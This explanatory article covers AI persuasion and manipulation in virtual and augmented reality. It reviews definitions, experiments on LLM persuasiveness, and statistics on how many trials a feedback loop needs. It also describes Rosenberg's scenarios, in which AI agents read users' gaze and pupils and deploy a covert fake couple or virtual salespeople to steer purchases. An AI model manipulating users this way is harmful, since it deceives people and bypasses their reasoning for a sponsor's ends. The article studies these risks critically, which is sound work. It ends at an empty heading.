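# AI persuasion and manipulation in virtual and augmented reality

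## What AI persuasion, manipulation and immersive media are

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a conversation, and most of the conversations take place in a chat window. Headsets and smart glasses add two things a chat window lacks: sensors that measure the user, and control over part of what the user sees and hears. Researchers do not yet know whether that combination would let a company, a campaign or a government steer people more effectively than text already does, but several separate bodies of research are relevant.

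*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes "virtual spokespersons" that would read a customer's face, voice and pupils and adjust their pitch in a feedback loop. Rosenberg offers them as a forecast of what an advertising business model could bring, and as an argument for regulation. In a car showroom, for example, a customer wearing augmented-reality glasses might be approached by a computer-generated salesperson of about her own age, visible only to her and voiced by an LLM. It might open with the hiking trip she took last month. If sensors in the glasses recorded that her gaze had settled and her pupils had changed size while it described the engine, it would keep talking about engines. If her eyes wandered when it mentioned the sound system, it would change the subject.

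The scene depends on four abilities. The system has to predict which arguments will work on the customer, based on what it knows about her. Fitting a message to a person in this way is called tailoring. The system also has to sense her reactions from biosignals, which are bodily measures such as gaze, pupil size or heart rate that a device records without the user stating anything. It has to persuade her. Finally, it has to produce a voice, a body and a place in the room convincing enough for her to treat the figure as someone who is there.

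Researchers study these abilities with different methods, and a strong result on one is weak evidence about the others. Prediction studies compare an AI's guesses about people's answers with their actual answers, and an AI can do well on them without changing anyone's mind. The largest persuasion experiments measure whether people change their minds, but they use typed conversations with no camera on the participant. A sensor may track interest quite accurately without showing how a salesperson should use that information.

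### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, provides a workable set of definitions. It builds on an earlier taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Persuasion is the broad term for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Both a swindler and a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking use persuasion in this sense.

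Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts and sound reasons and lets her weigh them. The showroom salesperson does this if it puts the crash-test results of two cars side by side. Manipulation persuades by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. The salesperson manipulates the customer if it detects that she is an anxious parent and dwells on road deaths until she stops comparing prices, even if every statement it makes is true. Deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, is one form of manipulation. The salesperson deceives the customer if it tells her that another buyer is on the way to take the last car when no such buyer exists.

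Coercion and nudging are forms of influence that fall outside these categories. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices, as when someone threatens her with violence unless she signs a document. Nudging changes how options are laid out but leaves them all available, as when a cafeteria manager puts healthier food at eye level.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes a surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation and quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. The two figures contain the same information, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the first. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to frame the risk one way or the other, so choosing deliberately can't be manipulative. The entry's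 counter-example is a crowded subway car, where some jostling is unavoidable but that doesn't excuse a passenger who shoves a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, whoever renders a scene for a headset has to light it somehow, and could light the more expensive product slightly better.

Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure that stops short of coercion. Nagging and guilt trips don't fit the first definition well, because the target usually sees what is happening. If "bypassing reason" is widened to cover every non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation. Real conversations also mix different kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body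 in the same session.

The definitions are also hard to apply to machines, because it is unclear what it would mean for software to intend anything. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative *outputs* instead, as text that is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. An evaluator can check a transcript against this definition without deciding whether the model intended anything. If there is an intention, it may be the sponsor's.

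### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Influence can cause process harm, by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning, and outcome harm, by leaving that person or someone else worse off. Both Google DeepMind papers treat manipulation as always involving process harm, even when it fails or turns out well. A customer whom a salesperson frightens into buying a safer car has suffered process harm but may be better off with the car. Philosophers call such a wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it.

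Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but its outcome can still be harmful. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to cook a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An AI that encourages calorie counting may help one user reach a healthy weight but contribute to illness in another who is already underweight.

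Laws and experiments treat process harm and outcome harm differently. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which is mainly a test of outcomes. In their experiments, they count how often a model uses manipulative cues, as a proxy for process harm, and measure changes in belief and behaviour, as a proxy for outcome harm. The second proxy is looser, because a changed belief isn't necessarily harmful and may result as much from honest argument as from manipulation, and because researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers to measure it directly.

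People also can't be relied on to notice when they are being deceived. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examined typed conversations about British policy. It found almost no correlation (0.05, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccuracy is not always deception, but a listener who misses inaccurate claims will probably miss deception too.

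### Virtual and augmented reality

Virtual reality (VR) replaces the wearer's surroundings with a computer-generated scene in a headset. Augmented reality (AR) keeps the real surroundings and places computer-generated objects or people in them. Rosenberg defines AR more strictly than most. He argues that "true" AR begins when the wearer's brain builds one mental model containing both the real and the virtual things, and that smart glasses that display a line of text in front of the eye only annotate the view. For the brain to build that model, a virtual object must stay in place in three-dimensional space, respond to handling, and interact believably with real objects. Sight, sound and touch must also be synchronized. In research at a US Air Force laboratory in the early 1990s, a mismatch of as little as 70 milliseconds could spoil the effect.

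Rosenberg's list does not include high visual fidelity. A dim room seems as real as a bright one, but it stops seeming real when a leg passes through the table. By this reasoning, a roughly drawn virtual salesperson who walks around the desk could be more convincing than a photorealistic one who walks through it. Rosenberg considers the Apple Vision Pro and Meta Quest 3 headsets the first consumer devices to achieve true AR.

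Immersion is how fully a device surrounds the senses, and it depends mostly on technical factors such as visual detail and how stable the picture stays when the head turns. Presence is the user's feeling of being in the scene. *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* (Iffland, Volz and Gubi-Kelm, 2024) treats presence as mainly a result of immersion. *A Separate Reality*, a 2022 review by Slater and colleagues at the University of Barcelona, divides presence into two illusions. Place illusion is the sense of being in the depicted place, which depends on the scene changing correctly as the body moves. Plausibility is the sense that the events are really happening, which requires the scene to respond to users and fit their expectations. A small detail can destroy plausibility. In a simulated bar fight about football, some volunteers objected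 that no football fan would drink in a bar with that decor.

Users know throughout that none of it is real, yet people still jump back from a falling virtual cube. In a pilot study of a simulated 1983 rock concert, about half of the 20 participants perceived hostile or unsettling behaviour that nobody had programmed, such as audience members staring at them. Presence is therefore different from deception. A customer can respond to a virtual salesperson much as she would to a human one without being mistaken about what it is. Knowing what is virtual is a weaker safeguard in AR, because real and virtual people appear in the same room and she may not know which is which.

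An embodied agent is an AI conversation partner with a voice and an avatar, which is a visible body or face. *A Separate Reality* includes an early case of such a figure steering people, though without any conversation. In an experiment published in 2012, Kastanis and Slater put a learning program in control of a virtual human character. The program learned that people back away when the character comes too close, and it used this to move participants to a chosen spot. It influenced only where people stood, but it did so by exploiting a reflex that involves little reasoning.

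### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People who warn of superhuman persuasion may mean that an AI could persuade better than ordinary people, persuade better than the best human experts, or get almost anyone to believe or do almost anything. The second meaning is the most useful, and it matches how people describe chess programs as superhuman. Under this definition, an AI is superhuman at persuasion if it persuades more effectively than the best human persuaders on the same task, even if some people can still resist it.

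OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's scheme for rating catastrophic risks, had four levels for persuasion. "Medium" meant content about as persuasive as a reputable newspaper's opinion piece or a conversation with a typical person. "High" meant the effectiveness of a "country-wide change agent". Only the top level, "critical", counted as a superhuman threat, and it required a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Axios's *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" when the company dropped persuasion from the scheme. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now deals with the risk through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

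In text, AI has passed the first two thresholds, at least against the people researchers have tested. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than both members of the public and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Their results don't come close to the third threshold. Only 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, and the researchers were not asking anyone to act against their own interests.

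### How to read the experiments

The policy experiments show how most of this research works. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. Ratings can drift for reasons unrelated to the argument, so a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The percentage-point effect is the shift in ratings minus the control group's result. Elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

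The measured size of a persuasive effect depends on what the control group receives. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided information cards to read, so their comparison removes much of the effect of the information itself and leaves what the conversation added. A smaller effect in a study designed this way does not necessarily mean that the AI is less persuasive.

"Percentage points" can also refer to a share of people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of 19.7 points on petition signing, meaning that about 20 more people in every hundred signed than in the control group. An average shift on an attitude scale doesn't show how many people moved, because everyone may have moved a little or a few people a lot.

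Some papers report odds ratios instead, which are easy to misread. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose sponsored products at a rate of 61.2% in one condition and 22.4% in another, where random choice would produce 20%. The odds, meaning the share who chose a sponsored product divided by the share who did not, are about 1.58 and 0.29, so the odds ratio is about 5.5. Yet shoppers in the first condition were only 2.7 times as likely to choose a sponsored product. The same odds ratio can also correspond to very different changes in the rate. An odds ratio of 2 means an increase from 50% to 67%, but from 2% to only about 4%.

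A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters has a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.1. If the researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect, but it does not prove there was none. When the debaters came back after coaching, they improved by an estimated 1.0 point, with an interval of −0.5 to 2.5, so a modest gain remains possible.

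Attitude, behaviour and lasting change are separate outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on another. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, then eight persuasion strategies. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, although with so few data points, a moderate link could easily have been missed. Stronger evidence comes from the best strategy for changing attitudes, which was to pack the conversation with information about the issue. It came last for signatures, at 16.2 points against 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. One possible reason, from an exploratory analysis, is that attitudes moved mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who did.

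The effects shrink considerably over time. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants in the policy experiments for their views again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In a related experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

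## The theoretical case: a system that watches a person and adjusts its influence

Rosenberg's argument rests on a loop of four steps, which he calls the "AI Manipulation Problem". An AI system directs influence at an individual user, detects how that user reacts, adjusts its tactics, and repeats the cycle to get as close as it can to its objective. *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* (Rosenberg, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, uses the loop to distinguish immersive media from earlier media. Print, radio and television send out messages and collect little about the people who receive them. Social media companies track and profile their users but target them in groups, whereas a headset platform could track and target one person in real time.

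### The loop as a thermostat

Rosenberg borrows his terms from control theory, the branch of engineering about steering a system towards a target. His model is a thermostat, and each of its parts corresponds to a part of the loop around a user.

| Part | In a heated house | Around a person wearing AI glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The temperature the homeowner sets | The sponsor's objective, such as the sale of a particular car |
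| Sensor | A thermometer | Cameras, microphones, eye trackers, perhaps a heart-rate monitor |
| Error | The gap between the set and the measured temperature | The gap between the behaviour the sponsor wants and the behaviour the sensors record |
| Controller | The thermostat, which switches the heater on and off | A generative AI system that changes what the user sees and hears |
| System under control | The house | The user |

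The thermostat comparison leaves out two difficulties. No sensor in a pair of glasses measures whether someone has decided to buy a car, whereas a thermometer measures the temperature the homeowner cares about. A persuader also has to find out which remarks sway a particular customer, and in which direction, while a thermostat's designer already knows that the heater warms the house.

Rosenberg's main example takes place in a coffeehouse. A man in AR glasses is looking for a new car, and a sponsor has paid the platform's operator for the right to target him. The controller waits until he glances away, then adds a couple to the next table, realistic enough to pass for customers. They make small talk within his hearing while the controller watches for signs that he is listening, such as a slight smile at a joke or a change in his pupils at a provocative remark. Once it detects one, the couple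 starts talking about how pleased they are with their new car. The loop then works as it did in the showroom, with the couple dwelling on whatever holds his attention. He never speaks to them and doesn't know that his face and body are steering the conversation.

This is deception even if everything the couple says about the car is true, because the man falsely believes he is overhearing two strangers with nothing to sell.

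The example also shows how well the controller would have to interpret people's reactions. In the 2023 version, dilating pupils are a sign that the man likes the car's horsepower. In the later chapter, his pupils contract when he hears something provocative. The 2023 version treats a rise in blood pressure as a reason to drop the subject of self-driving features, but excitement can raise blood pressure too. A controller that misread such a signal would adjust its pitch in the wrong direction.

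### Placements, spokespersons and altered surroundings

The couple is one of several tactics Rosenberg describes. Another is virtual product placement, in which a sponsor pays to have a promotional object or event blended into the scene. A sports fan might see a passer-by wearing his team's jersey with an advertisement for a bar a few blocks ahead. Other people on the same street might see something else, or nothing, so a friend beside him couldn't confirm what he saw.

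Virtual spokespersons talk to the user directly, as the car salesperson did. *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film made to warn policymakers, shows a husband, wife and son wearing AI glasses in a restaurant. Each sees a different-looking server, who reads that person's expressions and sells them more than they meant to order.

The server's appearance could also become part of the loop. Rosenberg imagines avatars that change their age, accent, clothing or mannerisms according to how the user has responded before. They might also borrow some of the user's facial features. He cites a 2008 Stanford study in which researchers blended voters' features into pictures of political candidates without the voters noticing, and says this made them 20% more likely to vote for the candidate. The study is evidence for the effect of blending faces, but not for the loop, because the pictures did not adjust to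 the voters' reactions.

The system could also change a person's surroundings. A shop might brighten the aisle with the more expensive goods, or put up virtual barriers to keep a customer out of another aisle. In Rosenberg's most extreme case, a city shows pedestrians a construction fence where there is really a homeless encampment. Such a tactic works by controlling what people have a chance to think about, so it needs no argument.

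### Seven asymmetries

Rosenberg lists seven advantages that an AI agent could have over the person it talks to. It could draw on a profile of her, while she would know nothing about it and would judge it by a face and voice chosen for effect (familiarity). It could read her emotions, while its own expressions would reveal nothing (emotion). The platform could record which tactics worked on her and reuse them through different characters, each of which she would take for a stranger (continuity). The agent could call up more facts than she could check during a conversation (information), use training in sales, negotiation and cognitive biases (strategy), and plan further ahead than she can (intelligence). Finally, if she came to see it as smarter than she is, she might stop thinking critically and defer to it (authority).

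Human sellers already have some of these advantages in a weaker form. A car dealer negotiates every day, while most customers do so once every few years. Most of the seven advantages also don't require a headset. A chatbot with a long memory could have all of them except the emotional one, and it could still look for signs of emotion in the user's words. The information asymmetry has some experimental support, since packing a conversation with information was the best strategy for changing attitudes in the petition experiments. For the others, the list gives reasons to expect an effect but no way to estimate its size.

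### How many attempts the loop needs

The adjusting step only helps if the controller can tell which tactic works better, and that takes data. Suppose it has two ways of presenting a car, and records after each attempt whether the customer agrees to a test drive. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offered drug-trial statisticians a rule simple enough to memorise for comparisons like this. For outcomes that either happen or don't, it becomes

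n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of attempts needed with each tactic, p is the average of the two success rates, and d is the difference between them. The rule assumes a significance level of 5% (two equally good tactics would look different 5% of the time) and a power of 80% (a real difference of size d would show up 80% of the time).

The 16 follows from those two standards. A standard error is the typical amount by which chance throws off an estimate. The measured difference must be at least about 2 standard errors to pass the 5% test. The true difference must be about 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.84 in all, to pass it 80% of the time. Squaring 2.84 and doubling the result, because chance affects both groups, gives about 16.

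If one tactic succeeds 30% of the time and the other 10%, p and d are both 0.2 and the controller needs 64 attempts with each. John D. Cook Consulting's *Binary outcome sample size calculator* uses the same example. If the rates are 12% and 10%, the controller needs about 3,900 attempts with each, or 7,800 in total. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed.

A platform can't collect 7,800 attempts from one person. At one sales pitch a day, that would take more than 21 years, and her tastes and needs would change in that time. A platform with a million users could gather the same amount of data in a day by trying one pitch on fewer than 1% of them. It therefore has to learn small differences between tactics from many users, and their combined data shows what works on average.

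Learning what works for whom is harder. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, shows that in an experiment on two equal groups, the estimate of the difference between the groups' effects has twice the standard error of the estimate of the average effect. If one pitch beats another by 2.5 percentage points among younger customers and by 1.5 among older ones, the average advantage is 2 points and the difference between the groups is 1. The difference is half as large as the average and its standard error is twice as large, so its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average's. Detecting it as reliably takes 4², or 16, times as many people. The 7,800 attempts become about 125,000, and that is only enough to compare two groups of customers.

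The factor depends on how much the advantage is assumed to differ between the two groups. If it is 3 points in one group and 1 in the other, 4 times the sample is enough. If it is 4 points in one and zero in the other, the original 7,800 is enough. Tailoring is easiest to learn when people differ sharply, which is also when it would make the most difference.

Even 125,000 attempts would be affordable for a large company. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations if a developer paid people $20 an hour to chat with an AI and report their opinions. That is enough for about 240 comparisons that each need 125,000 attempts.

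The rule may also set a stricter standard than a seller needs. It estimates how much data a confident conclusion requires, but a seller can favour whichever pitch is ahead so far and lose little if the two are nearly equal. Gelman says the factor of 16 does not generally apply to methods that combine new data with prior expectations. An LLM would have many such expectations, having learned from a great deal of human writing about selling and arguing. Barnes guesses that much of persuasion consists of fairly standard tactics, which a system would not have to rediscover with each customer.

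But acting early is also risky. Evan Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, a guide for people who test web pages, warns against checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look good, because chance will eventually produce a false winner. A system that adjusts after every remark is checking constantly, so it might stop talking about the engine just because the person was distracted by someone walking past the window.

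### Biosignals as stand-ins for success

Purchases make a poor feedback signal because they are rare and erratic. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. In their representative retail campaign, customers spent an average of $7 each during the study, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise spending by only 35 cents a person. By Lehr's rule, detecting an increase that small amid so much variation takes about 735,000 people in each group. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval on the return was still more than 100 percentage points wide, according to the published version of the paper, Lewis and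 Rao (2015).

Those were display advertisements that cost about 14 cents a person. Conversation may have much larger effects, and large effects are easy to detect. The gap of almost 39 points in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* would show up after about 26 attempts in each condition. But a car buyer makes only one decision, at the end, when it is too late to change the pitch.

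Biosignals would matter here because they arrive during the conversation. If the salesperson changes the subject twice a minute and the glasses record each time whether the customer's gaze settles, the system gets two trials a minute. If engines hold her gaze 30% of the time and upholstery 10%, the 128 trials needed to detect the difference would take a little over an hour. An eye tracker may take many readings a second, but readings taken during one remark are nearly identical, so each remark counts as about one trial. Fast signals could therefore let a system learn about a single person, at least where her reactions differ widely.

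However, the system would be learning what holds her gaze, while the sponsor wants a sale. Suppose a new script raises the share of customers who pay attention from 10% to 30%, and that attentive customers buy 12% of the time and inattentive ones 10%. Sales then rise from 10.2% to 10.6%. The controller would need 64 customers per script to detect the change in attention, but about 93,000 to detect the change in sales. Even that small gain assumes that attention causes buying, and some customers may pay attention because they had already decided to buy.

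Optimising for a stand-in can also lead a system away from its real goal. A system that sought the largest change in pupil size might learn to startle people. In the petition experiments, a system that optimised for attitudes would have chosen the least effective of the eight strategies for getting people to sign. Barnes raises a similar problem with her own 30 million conversations. Asking people what they think straight after a chat is easy, but they may not mean what they say, and the effect may not last. She suggests follow-up surveys and records of later product use, but these bring back the delay that the stand-in was supposed to remove.

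### Why people may be hard to move

Barnes's essay on whether persuasive AI could become a large-scale danger also contains a strong argument that it won't. Among our ancestors, people who were easy to manipulate would have been at a disadvantage, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to manipulate us. On this view, brief contact with someone we have no reason to trust should rarely change what we do in important matters.

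The evidence Barnes had in 2021 was mostly consistent with this. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have little or no effect. Only about 5% of Americans switched the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017. Studies of propaganda found that it shifted vote share by one or two percentage points, though often with only minutes of exposure a week. MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, had little success, although she thinks it was badly run. Faked photographs had long been possible without doing much harm.

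Psychologists have a fuller account of this resistance. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) argues that humans depend so heavily on what others tell them that they must have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews experiments on these mechanisms and finds that people compare a message with what they already believe and trust a source according to how competent and well-meaning it seems.

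Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that communication survives only if both sides gain from it on average. If listeners usually lost by listening, they would evolve to stop, as cave animals lose their sight. Some gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs, which shows that the gazelles are fit enough to outrun the dogs. A sick gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can rely on the signal. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to something useful. Mercier thinks humans became able to accept much more information than other apes because they could check it, and he rejects the idea that humans started out gullible and gradually became suspicious.

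He was not worried that AI would make public debate much worse. The internet already holds far more articles than anyone will read, so attention is the scarce resource, and even a more persuasive article has no effect unless someone reads it. He added that he knew little about LLMs.

Mercier's case is stronger against mass propaganda than against the loop. A company that controls someone's glasses can get their attention much more easily than the writer of an article can, at least while they are wearing them. Mercier also says that people resist mass media partly because they can't argue back, and that they change their minds quite readily when someone they are talking to gives them a good argument. LLMs can hold that kind of conversation. In the policy experiments, one short conversation with an AI shifted views by more than Barnes's 2021 evidence would suggest, though the small effect that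 remained months later is closer to what Barnes and Mercier would expect.

People might also not become vigilant at all. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, starts from the fact that people judge a speaker by signs that are hard to fake. Someone who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually studied it, and someone who gives us patient attention is giving up time. An LLM produces fluency and warmth with almost no effort. It also has no visible stake in the outcome, although the company behind it may have one. People become more critical when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them, but asking for help doesn't look like a situation where that would happen, and overhearing strangers in a coffeehouse looks even less like one.

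Maynard presents this as a hypothesis and has not measured the effect. He writes about AI meant to be helpful and sets deliberate manipulation aside, so applying his idea to Rosenberg's couple extends it. He also points out that much of our vigilance is learned. People grew sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they may also learn to distrust a charming machine.

### Long acquaintance

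Barnes herself answers the evolutionary argument by saying that AI should be compared to friends and partners, not to strangers met briefly. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than advertisements do, and the main limit on their influence has been the number of hours one human can spend with another, a limit an AI does not have. She suggests that an AI may come to influence people as a charismatic, opinionated spouse does, even if it argues no better than a person. She admits that data on spouses is hard to get. People tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which makes it difficult to tell influence from selection.

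She describes two forms this could take. In one, a companion persona forms an emotional bond with someone over several months. In the other, an assistant earns trust by being right about daily matters the user can check, such as train times, until the user also turns to it for questions they can't check and perhaps lets it summarise their news. In 2021 Barnes gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans. She gave 15% to a much more demanding case, in which an AI warns the people it talks to that it may lie, and half of them still come to trust it more than any other source. She called the numbers "very made-up".

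Vigilance gives little protection against the assistant. If people trust sources that have proved competent and seem to mean well, they ought to trust a system that has given good advice for a year. Mercier would answer that people notice when a source misleads them and stop listening. This works for train times, but less well for a choice between two pension funds, where the user may not learn for decades whether the advice was good, or for a news summary, where she never sees what the assistant left out.

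Rosenberg (2026) has moved in the same direction, in a January essay that compares a tool with a prosthetic. A bicycle amplifies what the rider does and leaves her to steer. An assistant in a user's glasses or earbuds takes in what she does and also feeds advice back to her all day, so it becomes hard to say whether she, the software or the company behind it is in control. Because most of the advice would be useful, she might trust it too much when a sponsor had paid for it. This version depends on time rather than on a photorealistic couple or a pupil sensor, and time also gives the loop the repeated trials that a single sales pitch lacks.

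### What would have to be measured

The theory makes a reasonable case that the loop is feasible. A platform could learn which tactics work on average by pooling data from many users, and could learn an individual's stronger preferences from signals that arrive quickly or by observing the person over a long period. To test this, experiments should have the same persuader talk to similar people with and without access to their biosignals. Researchers should record what people buy or do, then follow up months later. Without this comparison, they couldn't tell whether a virtual salesperson succeeded because of its sensors or through its arguments alone.

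Deciding whether the result was manipulation requires more evidence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll and colleagues, finds that definitions of manipulation depend on four factors: the system's incentives, intent, covertness and harm. None of them is simple to measure. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective. It treats the shift in a user's beliefs as a measurable short-term effect, but that shift doesn't show whether the steering was covert.

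Control theory can't establish how large the effect would be. Rosenberg writes that the loop could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed, but feedback can only pick the best of the available tactics, just as a thermostat can't make a house warmer than its heater allows. Suppose half of all customers respond to pitch A 12% of the time and to pitch B 10% of the time, and the rates are reversed for the other half. A seller who uses the same pitch on everyone succeeds 11% of the time, while a system that always picks the better pitch for each customer succeeds 12% of the time. If the two rates were 60% and 10%, the same system would raise success from 35% to 60%. Only experiments can show which case is closer to the truth.

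## How well AI predicts what people will think and do

An AI system that always chose the right pitch for each customer would have to predict each customer's response to words they have not yet heard. Researchers have mostly tested AI on easier kinds of prediction.

The easiest thing to predict is the average response of a population, such as the share of car buyers who would pay extra for better brakes. A narrower target is a choice within a known task, such as which of two slot machines a volunteer will play next, given her earlier plays. Another is how a particular customer, rather than customers in general, would answer a question. A manipulator needs to predict how that customer's response would change if the message were different.

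Predicting what someone will do doesn't show how different messages would affect them. If a virtual salesperson correctly predicts that a customer will buy the car, but she would buy it after any pitch, the prediction doesn't help it choose a pitch. Predictions about alternative messages are also hard to check, because she can hear only one opening pitch and nobody can observe how she would have reacted to another.

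### What a correct guess is worth

Suppose a charity has two appeals for donations. Half the people on its list respond to appeal A 15% of the time and to appeal B 5% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. If the charity sends everyone the same appeal, 10% respond. If it sends each person the better one, 15% respond. If it uses a predictor that picks the better appeal for 60% of people, 11% respond (0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5%).

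Choosing an appeal at random would be right half the time and would produce a 10% response rate, the same as sending everyone a single appeal. Being right 60% of the time achieves only a fifth of the possible gain. That may still be worthwhile, because it means 10,000 more responses on a list of a million people, although hardly anyone on the list could notice a difference in how they were treated.

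### Centaur and the next choice

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, an LLM trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes how Binz's team built it. The team wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, with each participant's whole session in one document. The documents contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks that ranged from memory tests to slot-machine games. The team then fine-tuned an existing LLM, Llama 3.1, by training it further on these documents. The original 70 billion parameters stayed fixed, and only a small set of added ones changed.

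Researchers test Centaur by giving it a participant's session up to some point and checking the probability it assigns to the choice the participant made next. A model that gives the actual choice 80% scores better than one that gives it 50%. Centaur did well on people whose data it had not seen. Even its critics Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) write in *Not Even Wrong* that it outperformed every specialised model of a single task.

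That test always shows the model what the person did up to that point. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) withheld this information and made Centaur play whole games by itself. In one game, the first slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 plays the odds swap without warning. People notice within several plays and switch. A crude model that repeats the player's last choice predicts most plays correctly, because people mostly repeat themselves, but on its own it tends to stay with the same machine indefinitely. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices better than the original Llama, yet it switched less reliably when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched.

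The choices in that game came from a standard mathematical model of learning, so the other two tests are closer to real behaviour. In one, people explore more when they have six plays left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own play didn't show this pattern. In the other, a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur was worse than the specialised model at both predicting and playing.

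Rosenberg's feedback loop would mostly use the kind of prediction Centaur is good at, because the glasses record what the customer has just done and the system has to predict only her next reaction. To plan a whole conversation in advance, or to rehearse it against a simulated customer, the system would need a model that keeps behaving like a person without data on a real customer's reactions.

Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur models behaviour without modelling thought. They argue that it could learn almost any regular pattern, including ones that no human mind shows, such as better memory for longer lists of words. Da Pelo and colleagues found that on one two-stage decision task, other LLMs fit human behaviour almost as well as Centaur when told only how the task works. A close fit is therefore poor evidence of human-like thinking. A manipulator could ignore this objection as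 long as the predictions held, but if a model has learned patterns without their causes, it is hard to know in which new situations the patterns will fail.

A flawed simulator may be good enough for some purposes. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents run a small research programme using Centaur in place of human participants. The agents studied how people choose between two products described by up to five features, some more reliable guides than others. In each of 25 rounds, they designed experiments to distinguish two competing theories, collected Centaur's choices, and rewrote the theory that fitted worse.

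The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one predicted the share of people who chose each product with a mean squared error of 0.021, or a typical miss of about 14 percentage points. An established theory, that people decide based on the most reliable feature that differs between the products, had an error of 0.110, or about 33 points. Even theories that the agents had developed from those same ten experiments did only slightly better than the Centaur-based one, with an error of 0.018.

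Jagadish and colleagues explain this by noting that the agents only needed Centaur's behaviour to favour the better theory, not to match human behaviour exactly. Similarly, a seller who tries two scripts on simulated customers only needs to learn which one works better. But the result came from a single run on a task that suited Centaur, because it resembled the training data and no choice depended on an earlier one. In a conversation, almost every remark depends on what came before.

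### Digital twins and two headline figures

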